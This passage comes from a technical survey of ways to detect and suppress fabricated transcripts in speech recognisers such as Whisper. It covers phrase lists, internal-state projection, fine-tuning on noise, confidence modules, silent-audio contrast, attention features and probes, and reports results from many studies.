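A longer list catches more fabricated text. Zolkepli merged four public sources into a list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On real recordings in which a voice detector had found no speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a listed phrase, as did 72.1% of the faster turbo version's. But 18–22% of the outputs on clips with speech from the same pool matched too. Some of those were probably also fabricated, but people do say "thank you", and matching a list can't separate real uses from fabricated ones. As Zolkepli concludes, a phrase list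 is useful only when something else has already established that the clip contains no speech.

### Suppression inside the network

The methods in the table's two projection rows change Whisper's internal state during transcription without retraining it. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala collected the decoder's state, a long list of numbers, for non-speech clips that Whisper transcribed as text and for others that it correctly left empty. They paired states from the two groups and found the few directions in which the pairs differed most. For large-v3, they used four directions in layer 28 of the decoder.

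During transcription, their software removes the part of the state that lies along those directions:

new state = state − α × (part of the state along the chosen directions)

With α = 1, the projection removes the state's entire component along the chosen direction. For example, if that direction is the first axis, the state (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Removing this component raises the no-speech probability for noise, so more clips exceed the 0.6 threshold. The selective version first transcribes normally and applies the projection only if the original no-speech probability is at least 0.05.

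The selective version fabricated slightly fewer transcripts from noise than WhisperX but also rejected some real speech. At the rates in the table, a service with 1,000 speech clips and 100 noise clips would get about four fabricated transcripts and lose about 29 speech clips, compared with five and none for WhisperX. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping rejected clips for review, which would reduce the harm. The method mainly makes sense for an operator who cannot add a voice detector. The loss of speech also varied by model: on the harder audiobook clips, the selective version rejected 9.97% with Whisper medium, 2.58% with Whisper small and 1.40% with large-v3.

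Aparin and colleagues intervened earlier, in the encoder. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an internal state as many features, only a few of them active at once, and then rebuilds the state from those features. For large-v3, the autoencoder has 10,240 features, with 50 active at each position. They used logistic regression to find the features that best distinguished non-speech clips that passed Whisper's filter from those it rejected, then shifted the ten most informative features away from the pattern linked to fabrication.

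Doing this in two encoder layers reduced the share of non-speech clips that got past the filter from 86.88% to 27.33%, but raised the word error rate on clean audiobooks from 2.11% to 3.70%. Doing it in only the last layer let 29.03% of the clips through with a word error rate of 2.38%, which seems a much better trade-off. Because changing the encoder helps, the results also suggest that the decoder's language prior does not fully explain fabrication, since signs of it are present before the decoder produces anything.

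The method made Chinese transcription much less accurate. With the two-layer version, the character error rate on read Chinese sentences rose from 9.29% to 59.92%, which an operator testing only in English would have missed. Aparin and colleagues think this is partly because the autoencoder's training data contained no Chinese speech.

### Fine-tuning on non-speech audio

A developer can also train the recogniser to output nothing for noise. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) identified three attention heads in each decoder layer of large-v3 as the main contributors to fabrication. (Attention heads determine how much each part of the input affects the next token.) It then trained only those heads, a small part of the model, on noise recordings with empty transcripts.

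On UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds, this reduced the fabrication rate to 15.51%, compared with a baseline of 95.98% measured by Aparin and colleagues. The word error rate on clean audiobooks rose only slightly, from 2.11% to 2.19%. Aparin and colleagues' own method reached a fabrication rate of 19.88% and harmed the transcription of speech more.

Training on noise can teach a model to output nothing even when someone is speaking. Zolkepli therefore tested whether models could still transcribe the stock phrases when they were spoken, using 6,267 synthetic speech clips in 83 languages. A Malay version of Whisper whose training data included non-speech audio produced words on only 16.7% of the silent clips. But it recovered 41.1% of the spoken phrases, against 69.8% for large-v3, and output nothing for 58.0% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated. Specialising in Malay must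 account for part of these failures, because the model had also become much worse at most other languages.

Zolkepli's own experiment is better controlled. He fine-tuned large-v3 twice in each of 33 configurations, once with 22,845 synthetic recordings of the invented phrases and once without them. Both training sets also included noise, music and silence with empty transcripts, and some ordinary speech. Adding the recordings made the model output fewer words on real voice-free audio in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved phrase recovery in 32.

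The table shows the model that Zolkepli considers the best, along with its twin trained without the spoken phrases.

| Model | Words on real voice-free audio | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, English audiobooks | Character error rate, average of 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuned without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
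| Fine-tuned with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

The best model produced words on 2.4% of the artificial silence clips (one of 42), but on almost half of the real voice-free clips. This model and its twin without spoken phrases are also one of the two exceptions to the general pattern, since the twin produced words much less often. The spoken phrases restored this model's ability to transcribe speech, but also made it produce words more often when there was no speech.

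Most of the voice-free clips were in the test because large-v3 had produced words on them. That selection largely explains its 99.9% rate, and the 47.8% is roughly the share of known failures that remained, not an estimate for ordinary background noise. An operator who ran the same voice detector first would never have sent these clips to Whisper.

It is also unclear why adding the spoken phrases helped. They reduced the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%, so the same number of ordinary spoken sentences might have helped as much. Zolkepli regards this shift in balance as part of how the method works, but did not test ordinary sentences. The training and test phrases were both synthetic speech, which may have made recovery look better than it would be with real speakers. Every fine-tuned model was worse than the original across the 58 languages, although most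 kept their accuracy in English.

### Noise and whispered speech

Whispered speech is hard for all these methods because the vocal folds don't vibrate, so it sounds much like noise. A recogniser that ignores faint sounds to avoid transcribing wind will also miss whispers.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper-Aware LLM*, addressed both problems in a model that has no connection with OpenAI's Whisper, despite the name. They added a small module to Qwen2-Audio and trained it to predict the pitch of the voice from the encoder's output. When the prediction is poor, the module gives that slice of sound a low confidence score:

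confidence = 1 − (prediction error / maximum error), with the error capped at the maximum

The decoder then gives less weight to slices with low confidence. The module also learns to reconstruct hidden parts of the encoder's output, and it passes the decoder a summary of the signal's overall quality.

On a set of 1,000 difficult noise clips, the model produced text for 4.5% of those without transcribable speech. Three other recent recognisers did so for 25.2% to 29.3%, and a fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio without the module did so for 35.5%. Although the model produced text for fewer noise clips, it did not miss more whispers, and its character error rate on whispered Chinese was 1.31%, against 1.58% for the best of the other models.

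That is a better combination than Zolkepli's fine-tuned models achieved, though on different audio and in fewer languages. The module may not be the only cause of this result, because Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning data included 200 hours of pure noise, and they do not report whether the Qwen2-Audio baseline was trained on it. When they tested the module's parts separately, they measured only errors on whispered speech, so each part's contribution to the 4.5% is unknown.

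## Training a separate confidence model

A developer can train a second, smaller network, called a confidence estimation module, to estimate whether each word in a transcript is right. A speech detector can't do this, because it only removes recordings that contain no speech. The module does the same job as the 13-input network that Weintraub and colleagues built for a pipeline recogniser, but it takes its inputs from inside the end-to-end recogniser.

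### Labels and loss

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, trained an early module on 100 hours of audiobooks. The procedure was:

1. Run the finished recogniser on transcribed speech and keep its eight best transcripts of each utterance.
2. Align each transcript with the reference in the way that needs the fewest substitutions, insertions and deletions.
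3. Label each output token 1 if it matches the reference, and 0 if it is a substitution or an insertion.
4. Train the module to predict these labels, leaving the recogniser unchanged.

If the reference is "A B C D" and the output is "A C C D", the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1. The module's inputs are the token, the decoder's internal state and the part of the audio the decoder was attending to. It had one hidden layer and made the recogniser only 0.4% larger. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

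loss = −average of [c × ln p + (1 − c) × ln(1 − p)]

Here c is the label and p is the module's confidence. At a confidence of 0.95, the loss is 3.0 for a wrong token and 0.05 for a right one.

On the harder of two audiobook test sets, the area under the precision-recall curve for correct tokens rose from 0.912 with softmax probabilities to 0.958 with the module. But normalised cross entropy fell from 0.131 to 0.019, so the module's scores ranked tokens better but were less accurate as probabilities. After the researchers fitted a calibration map to both sets of scores, the module also had the better normalised cross entropy, at 0.275 against 0.172. A trained module may still need the same calibration step as raw token scores.

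A good recogniser makes few mistakes for the module to learn from. If 95% of its words are right, a module that always outputs 0.95 already has a low loss. *TeLeS* (2024) notes that earlier work gave the rarer class more weight. Here, weighting each wrong word 19 times as heavily as a right one balances the two classes, but it also shifts the scores. For a word with a 95% chance of being right, the weighted loss is lowest at a score of 0.95 / (0.95 + 19 × 0.05), or 0.50, so the developer has to recalibrate afterwards. Li and colleagues instead blanked out more of the audio during the module's training so that the recogniser made more mistakes.

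### From tokens to words

Labelling each token as correct or incorrect causes errors when a word can be split in more than one way. In *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2021) give the example of a recogniser that writes "morning" as "mor" and "ning" when the reference has "morn" and "ing". The word is correct, but both tokens are labelled as incorrect.

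Their module aligns whole words and produces one score at the last token of each, using attention over the earlier tokens and the audio. On about 14,000 Google voice searches, AUROC for detecting wrong words was 0.873 with softmax probabilities, 0.885 with a token-level module and 0.928 with the word-level one. Letting the module compare eight alternative transcripts, which provide a little of the information a lattice offered, raised it to 0.941. On synthetic map queries full of rare names, all these changes together raised AUROC only from 0.882 to 0.911.

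### Deleted words

Like raw token scores, these modules can't score a word that the recogniser left out, so a transcript can consist entirely of high-confidence words and still lack half of what the speaker said. Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence*, added an output that predicts how many words are missing from each gap, including the gaps before the first word and after the last. If m is the predicted number and e the true one, the loss for a gap is

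m − e × ln m

This comes from the Poisson distribution, which suits counts. When one word is missing, predicting 0.1 costs 2.4 and predicting 1 costs 1.0.

The system can then estimate the word error rate without a reference:

(deletions + insertions + substitutions) / (words in the output + deletions − insertions)

Suppose a ten-word transcript has 0.8 expected substitutions, 0.2 expected insertions and 1.0 expected deletions. The average word confidence is 0.90, which suggests an error rate of 10%. Including deletions raises the estimate to 2.0 / 10.8, or 18.5%.

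In one test utterance, the recogniser dropped the street name "Upsal" and transcribed the next word, "at", as "absolut". A confidence module trained only on words gave "absolut" a confidence of 0.62. One also trained on deletions and whole utterances gave it 0.24, but still gave 0.92 to the following word, which was also wrong. Across all the voice searches, the typical error in estimating an utterance's accuracy fell only from 0.226 to 0.213, so deletion prediction helps but leaves the estimate rough.

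Another approach scores the whole transcript directly. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to distinguish correct transcripts from the recogniser's own wrong ones, which takes deletions into account without counting them. On the harder audiobooks, its area under the precision-recall curve for whole utterances was 0.679, compared with 0.529 for the recogniser's raw score. Averaging the scores of a token-level module did slightly worse than the raw score, at 0.501.

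### Fine-tuning Whisper to score a transcript

These modules depend on the internal features of one recogniser. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned Whisper to take a recording and a finished transcript and return a confidence score for each word. They kept the encoder fixed and trained a copy of the decoder on about 1,700 hours of speech, using alignment to label each word right or wrong.

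The smallest version, about the size of a strong conventional module, performed similarly to that module on speech like its training data. It did better on most of eight other datasets but worse on Italian. A version built on Whisper large beat the conventional module on all nine datasets, which suggests that what Whisper learned from its much larger training set carries over to judging transcripts. However, the large version needs far more compute to run.

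The model needs only audio and text, so it can score transcripts from other recognisers, including commercial services that return no token probabilities. Aggarwal and colleagues tested it on another company's recogniser. However, a scorer built from Whisper may share Whisper's biases about which sentences are plausible, and so give high scores to text that Whisper invented.

### A classifier for sudden drops in confidence

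Corpataux and colleagues trained a much smaller model, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were Whisper's token confidence and features of the surrounding text. Their main new feature, Local Confidence Drop, measures sudden dips in confidence between neighbouring tokens. Like the lowest-pair score, it could mark where the invented mixing bowl sentence begins but would miss most of the sentence.

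The classifier's average precision of 0.64 on FLEURS was consistently above its baseline (p < 0.001). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't indicate how large it is. Corpataux and colleagues conclude that hallucinations appear as local discontinuities. However, Whisper's mistakes on read sentences are probably mostly misheard words, so 0.64 is best read as a score for detecting recognition errors of all kinds, not hallucinations specifically.

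### Unfamiliar speech

A confidence model is usually trained on the same kind of speech as the recogniser, and it gets worse as speech differs more from that training data. *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained a whole-utterance confidence model on audiobooks and tested it on talks and telephone calls. The table gives the equal error rate for separating correct transcripts from wrong ones.

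| Speech | Softmax probabilities | Trained on audiobooks | With unlabelled data from the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 47.7% | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| Telephone conversations | 36.6% | 28.4% | 22.8% |

The results in the last column required no human transcripts of the new speech for training. Li and colleagues had the recogniser transcribe the new recordings and treated its output as the reference. They then masked parts of the audio, had the recogniser transcribe it again, and labelled the differences as errors. They also added a language model trained on text from the new setting.

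This improvement takes little effort, but it is risky with a recogniser that fabricates text. If the first transcription includes an invented sentence, that sentence becomes part of the reference, and the confidence model learns to score it as correct.

Calibration can fail more severely than ranking. Jia and Van hamme tested their own module and three larger ones, which had more inputs and parameters, on volunteers' recordings. When trained on a different domain, audiobooks, the larger modules still had word-level calibration errors of 20.9% to 21.9%, only slightly below the 23.8% for plain softmax. Training on the volunteers' speech cut these errors to between 5.1% and 13.2%.

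### Choices in building one

The main choice of features is between the recogniser's internal state and information available from outside it. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) found that both internal audio features and token probabilities helped. Its model looks for errors that a clearer repetition would fix. At a threshold where 70% of its alarms were right, the model found 32.5% of these errors in meetings recorded with distant microphones. It found 24.1% without the features from a middle layer of the encoder, and 28.2% without the probability statistics. A developer who expects to change recognisers may still prefer Aggarwal and colleagues' design, which accepts any transcript.

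Training time varies widely. Jia and Van hamme's module, which uses only scores from the beam search, trained in a few minutes on 20,000 utterances. *Accurate and Reliable Confidence Estimation Based on Non-Autoregressive End-to-End Speech Recognition System* (2023) reports that a larger model took about 30 hours to train on one GPU and that its results were sensitive to the training settings.

Parashar and colleagues' comparison also gives some idea of how much labelled speech is enough. They retrained four earlier estimators on their own labels and compared them with entropy, which needs no training. The table gives average precision and includes only the best of the four earlier estimators, Qiu and colleagues' design, which predicts deletions.

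| Speech | Training hours | Share of tokens wrong | Entropy | Qiu and colleagues | Parashar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI meetings | 62.9 | 0.215 | 0.387 | 0.551 | 0.565 |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 28.5 | 0.248 | 0.510 | 0.657 | 0.667 |
| NOTSOFAR-1 meetings | 6.2 | 0.164 | 0.392 | 0.565 | 0.598 |
| DiPCo dinner parties | 0.7 | 0.193 | 0.413 | 0.421 | 0.441 |

Six hours of labelled speech were enough to train a confidence model that did much better than entropy. With 0.7 hours the gain almost disappeared, and the other three earlier estimators did worse than entropy. A model trained on the larger dinner-party collection reached about 0.55 on DiPCo, so a developer with less than an hour of labelled speech would do better to use a model trained on similar recordings.

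Parashar and colleagues got their labels by comparing the recogniser's output from a distant microphone with its output from a microphone close to the speaker. Where no close recording exists, synthetic speech made from the reference transcript can replace it. This substitution lowered average precision by at most 0.018 on three of the four collections, but by 0.083 on NOTSOFAR-1.

All the modules above leave the recogniser fixed, so adding confidence scores doesn't change the transcripts. Updating the recogniser is a separate decision, and in Li and colleagues' out-of-domain tests it had mixed results. Further pretraining on the new audio cut the word error rate on telephone calls from 28.3% to 24.2%. But the equal error rate of the retrained word-level confidence model rose from 14.8% to 16.8%, so it was worse at separating mistakes from correct words at the threshold where its two error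 rates are equal. Its precision-recall area improved slightly.

After any change to the recogniser, a developer should at least recheck calibration and probably retrain the confidence module, because its inputs will have changed. *On Modeling ASR Word Confidence* (2019) explains that a voice assistant's language software has to behave consistently even when the recogniser supplying its confidence scores changes. Afshan, Kumar and Wu (2021), in *Sequence-level Confidence Classifier for ASR Utterance Accuracy and Application to Acoustic Models*, note that scores from two confidence models are not directly comparable, so an old threshold may not suit a new model.

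One study trained its confidence model to predict the share of words that were right so far in each utterance. When the speech changed from mixed speech to voice searches, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, while it fell from 0.95 to 0.78 for an ordinary word-level model. The choice of training target can therefore make a model's scores more stable, though this test changed the speech and not the recogniser.

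### Why rare fabrications are hard to learn

Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* describes invented passages as relatively rare but very serious, and local transcription mistakes as extremely common, so a confidence model learns mostly from the common mistakes. Li and colleagues' experiments used 100 hours of audiobooks, about 28,500 utterances. If a recogniser failed on them as often as Whisper large-v3 did on GigaSpeech in Zolkepli's test (0.41% of clips), the training set would contain about 117 failures among many thousands of misheard words, too few to affect the confidence model's average score much.

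Alignment can also give invented words the wrong label. In the bread recording, the reference ends in "butter", and Whisper's output contains that word twice, once in the sentence based on the speech and once in the invented recipe. Matching either one to the reference gives the same number of errors, so the software may label the invented "butter" as correct and the spoken one as wrong. Parashar and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over the plausible alignments, which gives each token a probability of error instead of a fixed label.

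Masking the audio to create more mistakes may even teach the confidence module to give a word high confidence because it is a plausible continuation, which it should not do for "bowl". When the recogniser correctly predicts a masked word from the rest of the sentence, the label is still 1.

Some training sets also leave out the outputs most likely to be invented. Afshan and colleagues removed one-word recordings because they offered no context, yet "you" and "okay" are among the most common fabrications in HALAS. Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinations, which had a similar effect.

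A developer can partly correct for this by adding recordings of silence, noise and music. Every output word for these recordings is wrong, so no annotator is needed. Invented passages within real speech are harder to collect because people have to listen for them. The developer should report the detection rate for these passages separately, at a false alarm rate acceptable for the service. The developer can also train the model directly on fabrication labels, as Waldendorf and colleagues did with attention patterns and Jasiński and colleagues did with Whisper's internal states.

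## Checking whether the output depended on the input

A confidence model may still give the invented "bowl" a high score. Another test is to replace the recording with silence and compare the probabilities the decoder gives the word. If "bowl" is almost as probable as before, the recording probably had little influence on it. "Bread", which the speaker did say, should become much less probable.

### Replaying the transcript without the audio

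*Residual Stream Contrast* uses this idea to detect fabrication in Whisper without training a classifier. The method is as follows:

1. Transcribe the recording as usual and save the tokens.
2. Feed the saved tokens back through the decoder with the real audio, and record the decoder's internal state at each position.
3. Feed the same tokens through again with null audio in place of the recording.
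4. Measure how much the states differ. A small difference suggests that the transcript did not need the recording.

Both passes must feed the decoder the same tokens, a technique called teacher forcing. If the decoder generated a new transcript from the null audio, the states would differ simply because the words did.

Suppose a recogniser gives the spoken word "bread" a probability of 0.90 with the recording and 0.05 without it, and gives the invented word "bowl" 0.98 and 0.97. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.89 for "bread" and 0.01 for "bowl", so it ranks the invented word below the spoken one, which rescaling the original probabilities could not do.

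This ratio also recovers something a pipeline recogniser had. By Bayes' theorem,

P(text | audio) / P(text) = P(audio | text) / P(audio)

The right-hand side measures how well the text explains the sound, much like the likelihood ratio in the older rejection tests. The pass without audio gives an estimate of P(text), but the estimate is biased because Whisper has learned to associate silence with particular phrases.

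*Residual Stream Contrast* compares internal states instead of probabilities. The residual stream is the list of numbers to which each decoder layer adds its output, and it can change even when the most probable token stays the same. The second pass should be fairly quick, since the decoder already has the whole text and can process every position at once.

On 325 Whisper outputs, the method had an AUROC of 0.948 and caught 82.2% of fabrications at a 5% false alarm rate. This is a very good result, but the outputs were a strictly selected subset, and if about half were fabrications, sampling error alone gives a plausible range of roughly 76% to 88% for the detection rate. On the larger set of 1,663 outputs, the method's AUROC was only slightly higher than that of average log probability, but it caught 18.6 percentage points more fabrications at the same false alarm rate. The gain in detection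 matters more than the gain in AUROC to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

#### Influence is not the same as support

A noise can influence the output without containing any words. If a slamming door makes the decoder more likely to produce one stock phrase than another, removing the sound changes the decoder's state, and the invented phrase may pass the test. A correct transcription can also fail the test. Whisper often writes "Thank you" for silence, so when a speaker really says it, the output may appear not to depend on the audio.

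Image captions contain both kinds of fabrication. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, gave models their own captions again with a blank grey image in place of the original. The models still predicted some of the invented objects at the same points in the captions, so those objects probably came from language habits. Other predictions changed without the original image, so the image had influenced them even though it didn't contain the invented objects. A test that only removes the input is likely to miss this second group.

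#### Using the contrast in other ways

Software can also use the comparison to change the output as the model generates it. *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding* (2025) does this for models that answer questions about sounds, and *TAD* (2026) builds on it with the formula

new score = (1 + α) × score with audio − α × score with silence

With α = 1, a token that scores 6 with the audio and 5 with silence gets 7. Another token that scores 5 with the audio and 1 with silence gets 9, so it ranks higher. This scoring favours answers that depend on the audio, but it doesn't give the operator a confidence score.

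*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) compares passes with and without the image in models that answer questions about pictures. Correct answers depended more on the image than wrong ones did. The paper then weights each token's entropy by its dependence on the image, measured by both the change in probabilities between the two passes and the attention to the image. On four datasets, this detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.68, which was 0.02 to 0.04 higher than plain entropy. Weighting by the change in probabilities alone raised AUROC by at most 0.014, and on two datasets it did slightly worse than plain entropy.

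Their weighting would work poorly for detecting fabricated transcripts. It reduces the influence of tokens that depend little on the image, but in a transcript, tokens that depend little on the input are the suspicious ones. The weights also add up to a fixed total for each answer, so an answer that ignores the image throughout gets the same total weight as one that relies on it throughout.

### Following the decoder's attention

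Attention weights offer a way to look for dependence in a single pass. At each step, every attention head in a speech language model divides its weight among positions that include the audio, the instructions and the text generated so far. During correct transcription, some heads move steadily forward through the recording. Waldendorf and colleagues show a head in Voxtral, Mistral's speech model, that moves forward in this way during a correct transcript but stays near the start of the audio during a fabricated one.

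They calculated four features for each head and averaged them over the output:

- the audio share, meaning attention to the audio divided by attention to the audio and the earlier output together
- the correlation between one step's attention to the audio and the next step's
- the entropy of the attention to the audio
- the entropy of the attention to the text

If a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the audio and 0.10 to the earlier output, the audio share is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. A high correlation between steps suggests that the head's attention has stopped moving through the recording.

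A logistic regression then combined the features into a probability of fabrication. Waldendorf and colleagues trained it on 40,000 outputs from parliamentary speeches in four languages. Their automatic rule had labelled 1,178 of Voxtral's outputs and 1,537 of Qwen2-Audio's as fabricated. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Its measure of uncertainty is perplexity or mean entropy, whichever did better.

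| Model and test speech | Uncertainty | Audio share | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral, parliamentary speeches | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Voxtral, telephone calls | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-Audio, parliamentary speeches | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-Audio, telephone calls | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On the speeches, the audio-share detector did much better than mean entropy for Voxtral. It found 61% of the labelled fabrications, and 68% of its alarms were correct. Mean entropy found 34%, and 55% of its alarms were correct. These figures apply to severe fabrications, because the labelling rule misses many of the less severe ones.

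On the telephone calls, which were unlike the training speech, perplexity did better than the trained detectors for Qwen2-Audio and needed almost no extra computation. Voxtral's detectors transferred better to the calls, especially when they used fewer features. A detector with 99 features scored 0.64 on the calls, compared with 0.55 for one with the full set of 3,840, and only 0.03 lower than the full-set detector on the speeches. The full-set detector had probably fitted peculiarities of the parliamentary recordings.

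The detectors did not transfer to speech translation. Those that Waldendorf and colleagues had trained on transcription flagged 84% of Voxtral's translations and 90% of Qwen2-Audio's, although only 5% counted as fabricated under the test. Retraining on translations raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.08 and 0.15 to about 0.44 for both models, but at their chosen thresholds the detectors still found fewer than three in ten of the fabricated translations.

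Whisper's attention to the audio can also be used to detect fabricated text without training a detector. *NPUsper* (2026), a system for running Whisper live on phones, stops generating when the final decoder layer's attention jumps backward, which it treats as a sign of fabrication.

#### How attention can mislead

A model can attend strongly to the audio while describing a sound that isn't in it. *From Attention to Semantics* (Sun, Lv and colleagues, 2026) analysed descriptions of 495 sound clips by Audio Flamingo 3, a model that describes and answers questions about audio. The model's total attention to the audio was similar for real and invented sounds, but it attended to different parts of the clip. For one clip, it correctly mentioned flowing water but invented a bleating goat.

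Sun and colleagues therefore compared the internal representation of the attended audio with representations of text. The nearest texts matched the description for the water but not for the goat. They also silenced the ten stretches of audio that received the most attention for "goat" and ran the model again. The new description mentioned neither the goat nor the water, so silencing the audio behind a suspicious phrase can remove genuine content too.

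Attention can also reflect how far the model is through its output. Chen and colleagues tested seven detectors of invented objects on captions for 5,000 images. Invented objects tend to come late in a caption, and using an object's position alone to detect them gave an average AUROC of 0.797 across six models. The best detector, which adds up the attention to the image, reached 0.813.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the detectors relied on position by deleting the sentences before an object or replacing them with uninformative ones that kept it in roughly the same place. In one model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained 93% of the resulting fall in the score based on attention to the image and 98% of the fall in the score based on attention to the earlier caption. Both detectors worked almost as well when the image was blank. When the prompt asked for the smallest objects first, so that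 invented objects came earlier, both detectors performed near chance.

The audio share may have a similar weakness, because a longer transcript has more earlier tokens to draw attention away from the audio, even if every word is right. Waldendorf and colleagues compared their detectors with uncertainty scores and other attention measures, but not with transcript length or word position. A developer should add both as baselines and replay the transcripts with silent audio. If a detector still separates good transcripts from bad ones, it isn't using the recording.

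### Probing the decoder's state

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. The simplest kind is linear:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h values are the numbers in the state, and training chooses the weights and the constant b. A probe learns whatever pattern in the state predicts the label. That pattern may not reflect whether the model used the audio, so a probe isn't a direct test of dependence.

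Glazer and colleagues trained their probe on the state at the end-of-text token. With Whisper large-v3, it reached 93.4% on audiobooks and 88.1% on volunteers' recordings. With Qwen2-Audio, it reached 70.2% and 83.6%. Each test set had just over 100 transcripts, again taken from the most and least accurate.

Telling speech from non-speech is easier still. Glazer and colleagues' probes did so with 100% accuracy at most of Whisper's middle and later layers. *The Null Token Knows* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports perfect separation from the first decoder layer onward in all six Whisper versions tested. But clips from the same collections appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise the collections. The paper also leaves out fabrication within real speech, where no one has yet achieved perfect separation.

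#### Results on human-labelled speech

Jasiński and colleagues compared several detectors on the human-labelled HALAS recordings, using Whisper large-v3. Their own probe took the decoder's state at every output token, from one or two layers, and fed these states to a bidirectional LSTM, a small network that processes a sequence in both directions. The comparison also includes the simpler final-token probe that Barański and colleagues refitted to the same labels.

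| Evidence | Needs a reference transcript | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's three built-in values | No | 23.6% |
| Language model judging the text | No | 32.8% |
| Text features | No | 37.7% |
| Decoder state at the final token | No | 53.1% |
| Decoder states for the whole output | No | 62.1% |
| Language model comparing two texts | Yes | 58.7% |
| Text features | Yes | 62.8% |
| Text features and decoder states together | Yes | 68.3% |

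Without a reference transcript, the decoder states were clearly the best evidence. They did almost as well as text features calculated with the correct transcript. Characters per second, a text feature that needs no reference, had an AUROC of 0.68 on its own because fabrication can produce too much text for the length of the audio. A score for how well a second speech model could align the text with the audio had an AUROC of only 0.61, which is surprisingly low for a feature that tests the text against the sound.

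The decoder-state F1 score depends on which data the researchers tested on. In cross-validation, where each fifth of the data serves in turn as the test set, five versions scored from 63.3% to 66.1%. On the separate test split, the score was 62.1%, and the other scores in the table appear to come from that split too. The paper once describes 65.5% as a test result, but the accompanying figures match a row of its cross-validation table, and its conclusion gives 62.1%.

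Most of the drop in F1, from 65.5% in cross-validation to 62.1% on the test split, seems to come from fabricated transcripts being rarer in the test split. The published figures imply that they made up about 25% of the cross-validation transcripts and 15% of the test transcripts. Precision fell from 68.1% to 58.1%, but the detection rate rose from 63.4% to 66.7%, and the implied false alarm rate fell from about 10% to 9%. The ranking was a little worse, though, with AUROC falling from 0.876 to 0.850.

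With those rates, only about 7% of the detector's alarms would be correct if 1% of segments contained fabrications.

The states also give some indication of how fabrication affects Whisper internally. Linear probes worked best in the middle layers, with an AUROC of up to 0.82, and worse in the first and last few. Averaging over the output worked better than taking the largest values, so Jasiński and colleagues concluded that fabrication causes a general shift in the states rather than an isolated spike. This is consistent with a decoder that keeps inventing text after the first unsupported word.

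#### What all the detectors missed

Jasiński and colleagues also compared which fabrications the decoder-state probe, the text classifier and the language model caught. All three caught the same 39% of fabrications, mostly invented phrases of several words. All three missed the same 12%, almost all of them single function words such as "was" or "The". The decoder-state probe caught 59% of one-word fabrications. It did best on recordings longer than eight seconds, where it caught 75% of fabrications of any length.

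An extra function word often does little harm, but an invented "not" can reverse a medical finding. A detector that works well on whole invented sentences offers little assurance that it will catch small invented words, so a reviewer who needs to be sure of the small words still has to listen to the recording.

The fused detector scored highest in the table, but it can't run on new recordings because half of its evidence comes from comparing the output with a correct transcript, which new recordings don't have. It can still help audit a recogniser on transcribed test data. A version that combined decoder states with the reference-free text features could run in deployment, but the improvement would probably be smaller because those text features are much weaker.

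### Probes for text read from images

Models that read text from images can make similar mistakes, and a wrong digit may look as fluent as the right one. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers 60 when a speed sign shows 50 mph. They trained probes to decide when a model should withhold its answer to a question about text in an image or video.

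Their best probe for hidden states works like this:

1. At each layer, average the model's states over the tokens of the answer.
2. Train a separate small network for each layer to predict whether the answer is correct.
3. Choose the five layers that do best on validation data.
4. Give the answer if at least three of the five networks predict that it is correct.

Another design averages each head's attention over the image and feeds the results from all layers to one network. Both designs need only the forward pass that produced the answer.

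The table shows the share of right decisions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A decision is right if a correct answer is given or a wrong one is withheld. The judge is a copy of the model fine-tuned to mark answers as true or false. The last row shows the score for withholding every answer, calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Mixed reading tasks | Charts, maps and web pages | Photographs and documents | First-person video |
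|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Attention probe | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Never answering | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The hidden-state probe was best on three of the four datasets, but the fine-tuned judge beat it on photographs and documents. On video, the judge did no better than a system that never answers. Averaged over the datasets, the probe scored 2.8 percentage points more than the best rival method for this model and 1.3 points more for Gemma3-12B. These gains are useful, but they cover wrong answers of every kind, many of which are probably misreadings of text that was actually present.

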